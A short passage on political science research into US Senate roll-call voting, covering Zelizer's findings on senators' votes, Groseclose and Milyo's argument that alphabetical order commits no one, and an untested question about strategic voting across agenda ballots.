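Zelizer also compared senators' votes with their constituents' preferences on some of the most prominent bills of the past two decades. Early voters can defect safely only if someone later in the order casts a decisive vote that their own constituents dislike. Zelizer found no senator who had done so. Prominent bills are a hard place to find such votes, however, because constituents are most likely to notice how their senators vote on them.

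Groseclose and Milyo's theory gives a reason to expect Zelizer's finding. A senator who votes early can still change that vote before the chair announces the result, and one who misses the first call can vote later. The alphabetical roll call therefore does not commit anyone to a position, so early voters gain little from voting early.

Neither side of the dispute tests whether senators look ahead to the next ballot in an agenda. Each roll call in these studies is a single yes-or-no choice, and the strategy at issue is leaving an unpopular vote to colleagues. A senator might ignore alphabetical order and still vote against an amendment they like because adopting it would make the bill fail on a later ballot.
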